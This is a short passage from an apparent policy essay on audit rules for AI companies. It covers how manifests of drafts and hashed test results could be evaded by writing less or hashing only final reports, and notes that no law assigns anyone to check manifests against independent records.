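People may also write less, which is a harder problem. Once a manifest lists a draft with an alarming sentence, a court can demand the draft and notice if it is missing. Axon's product manager gave a similar reason, "disclosure headaches", for not keeping the first drafts of police reports. Staff at an AI company might raise doubts by phone instead of in writing, and the reviewer would then receive a blander report. A rule that covers test results and the final evidence view, but not every working draft, reduces this risk but leaves out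 some of what Claude found in Anthropic's internal chats.

The rule would have to require companies to hash the raw results, because otherwise a company could comply by hashing only its final report. Even then, someone would have to compare the manifest with an independent record to check for missing runs, and none of these laws or policies makes anyone responsible for doing that.
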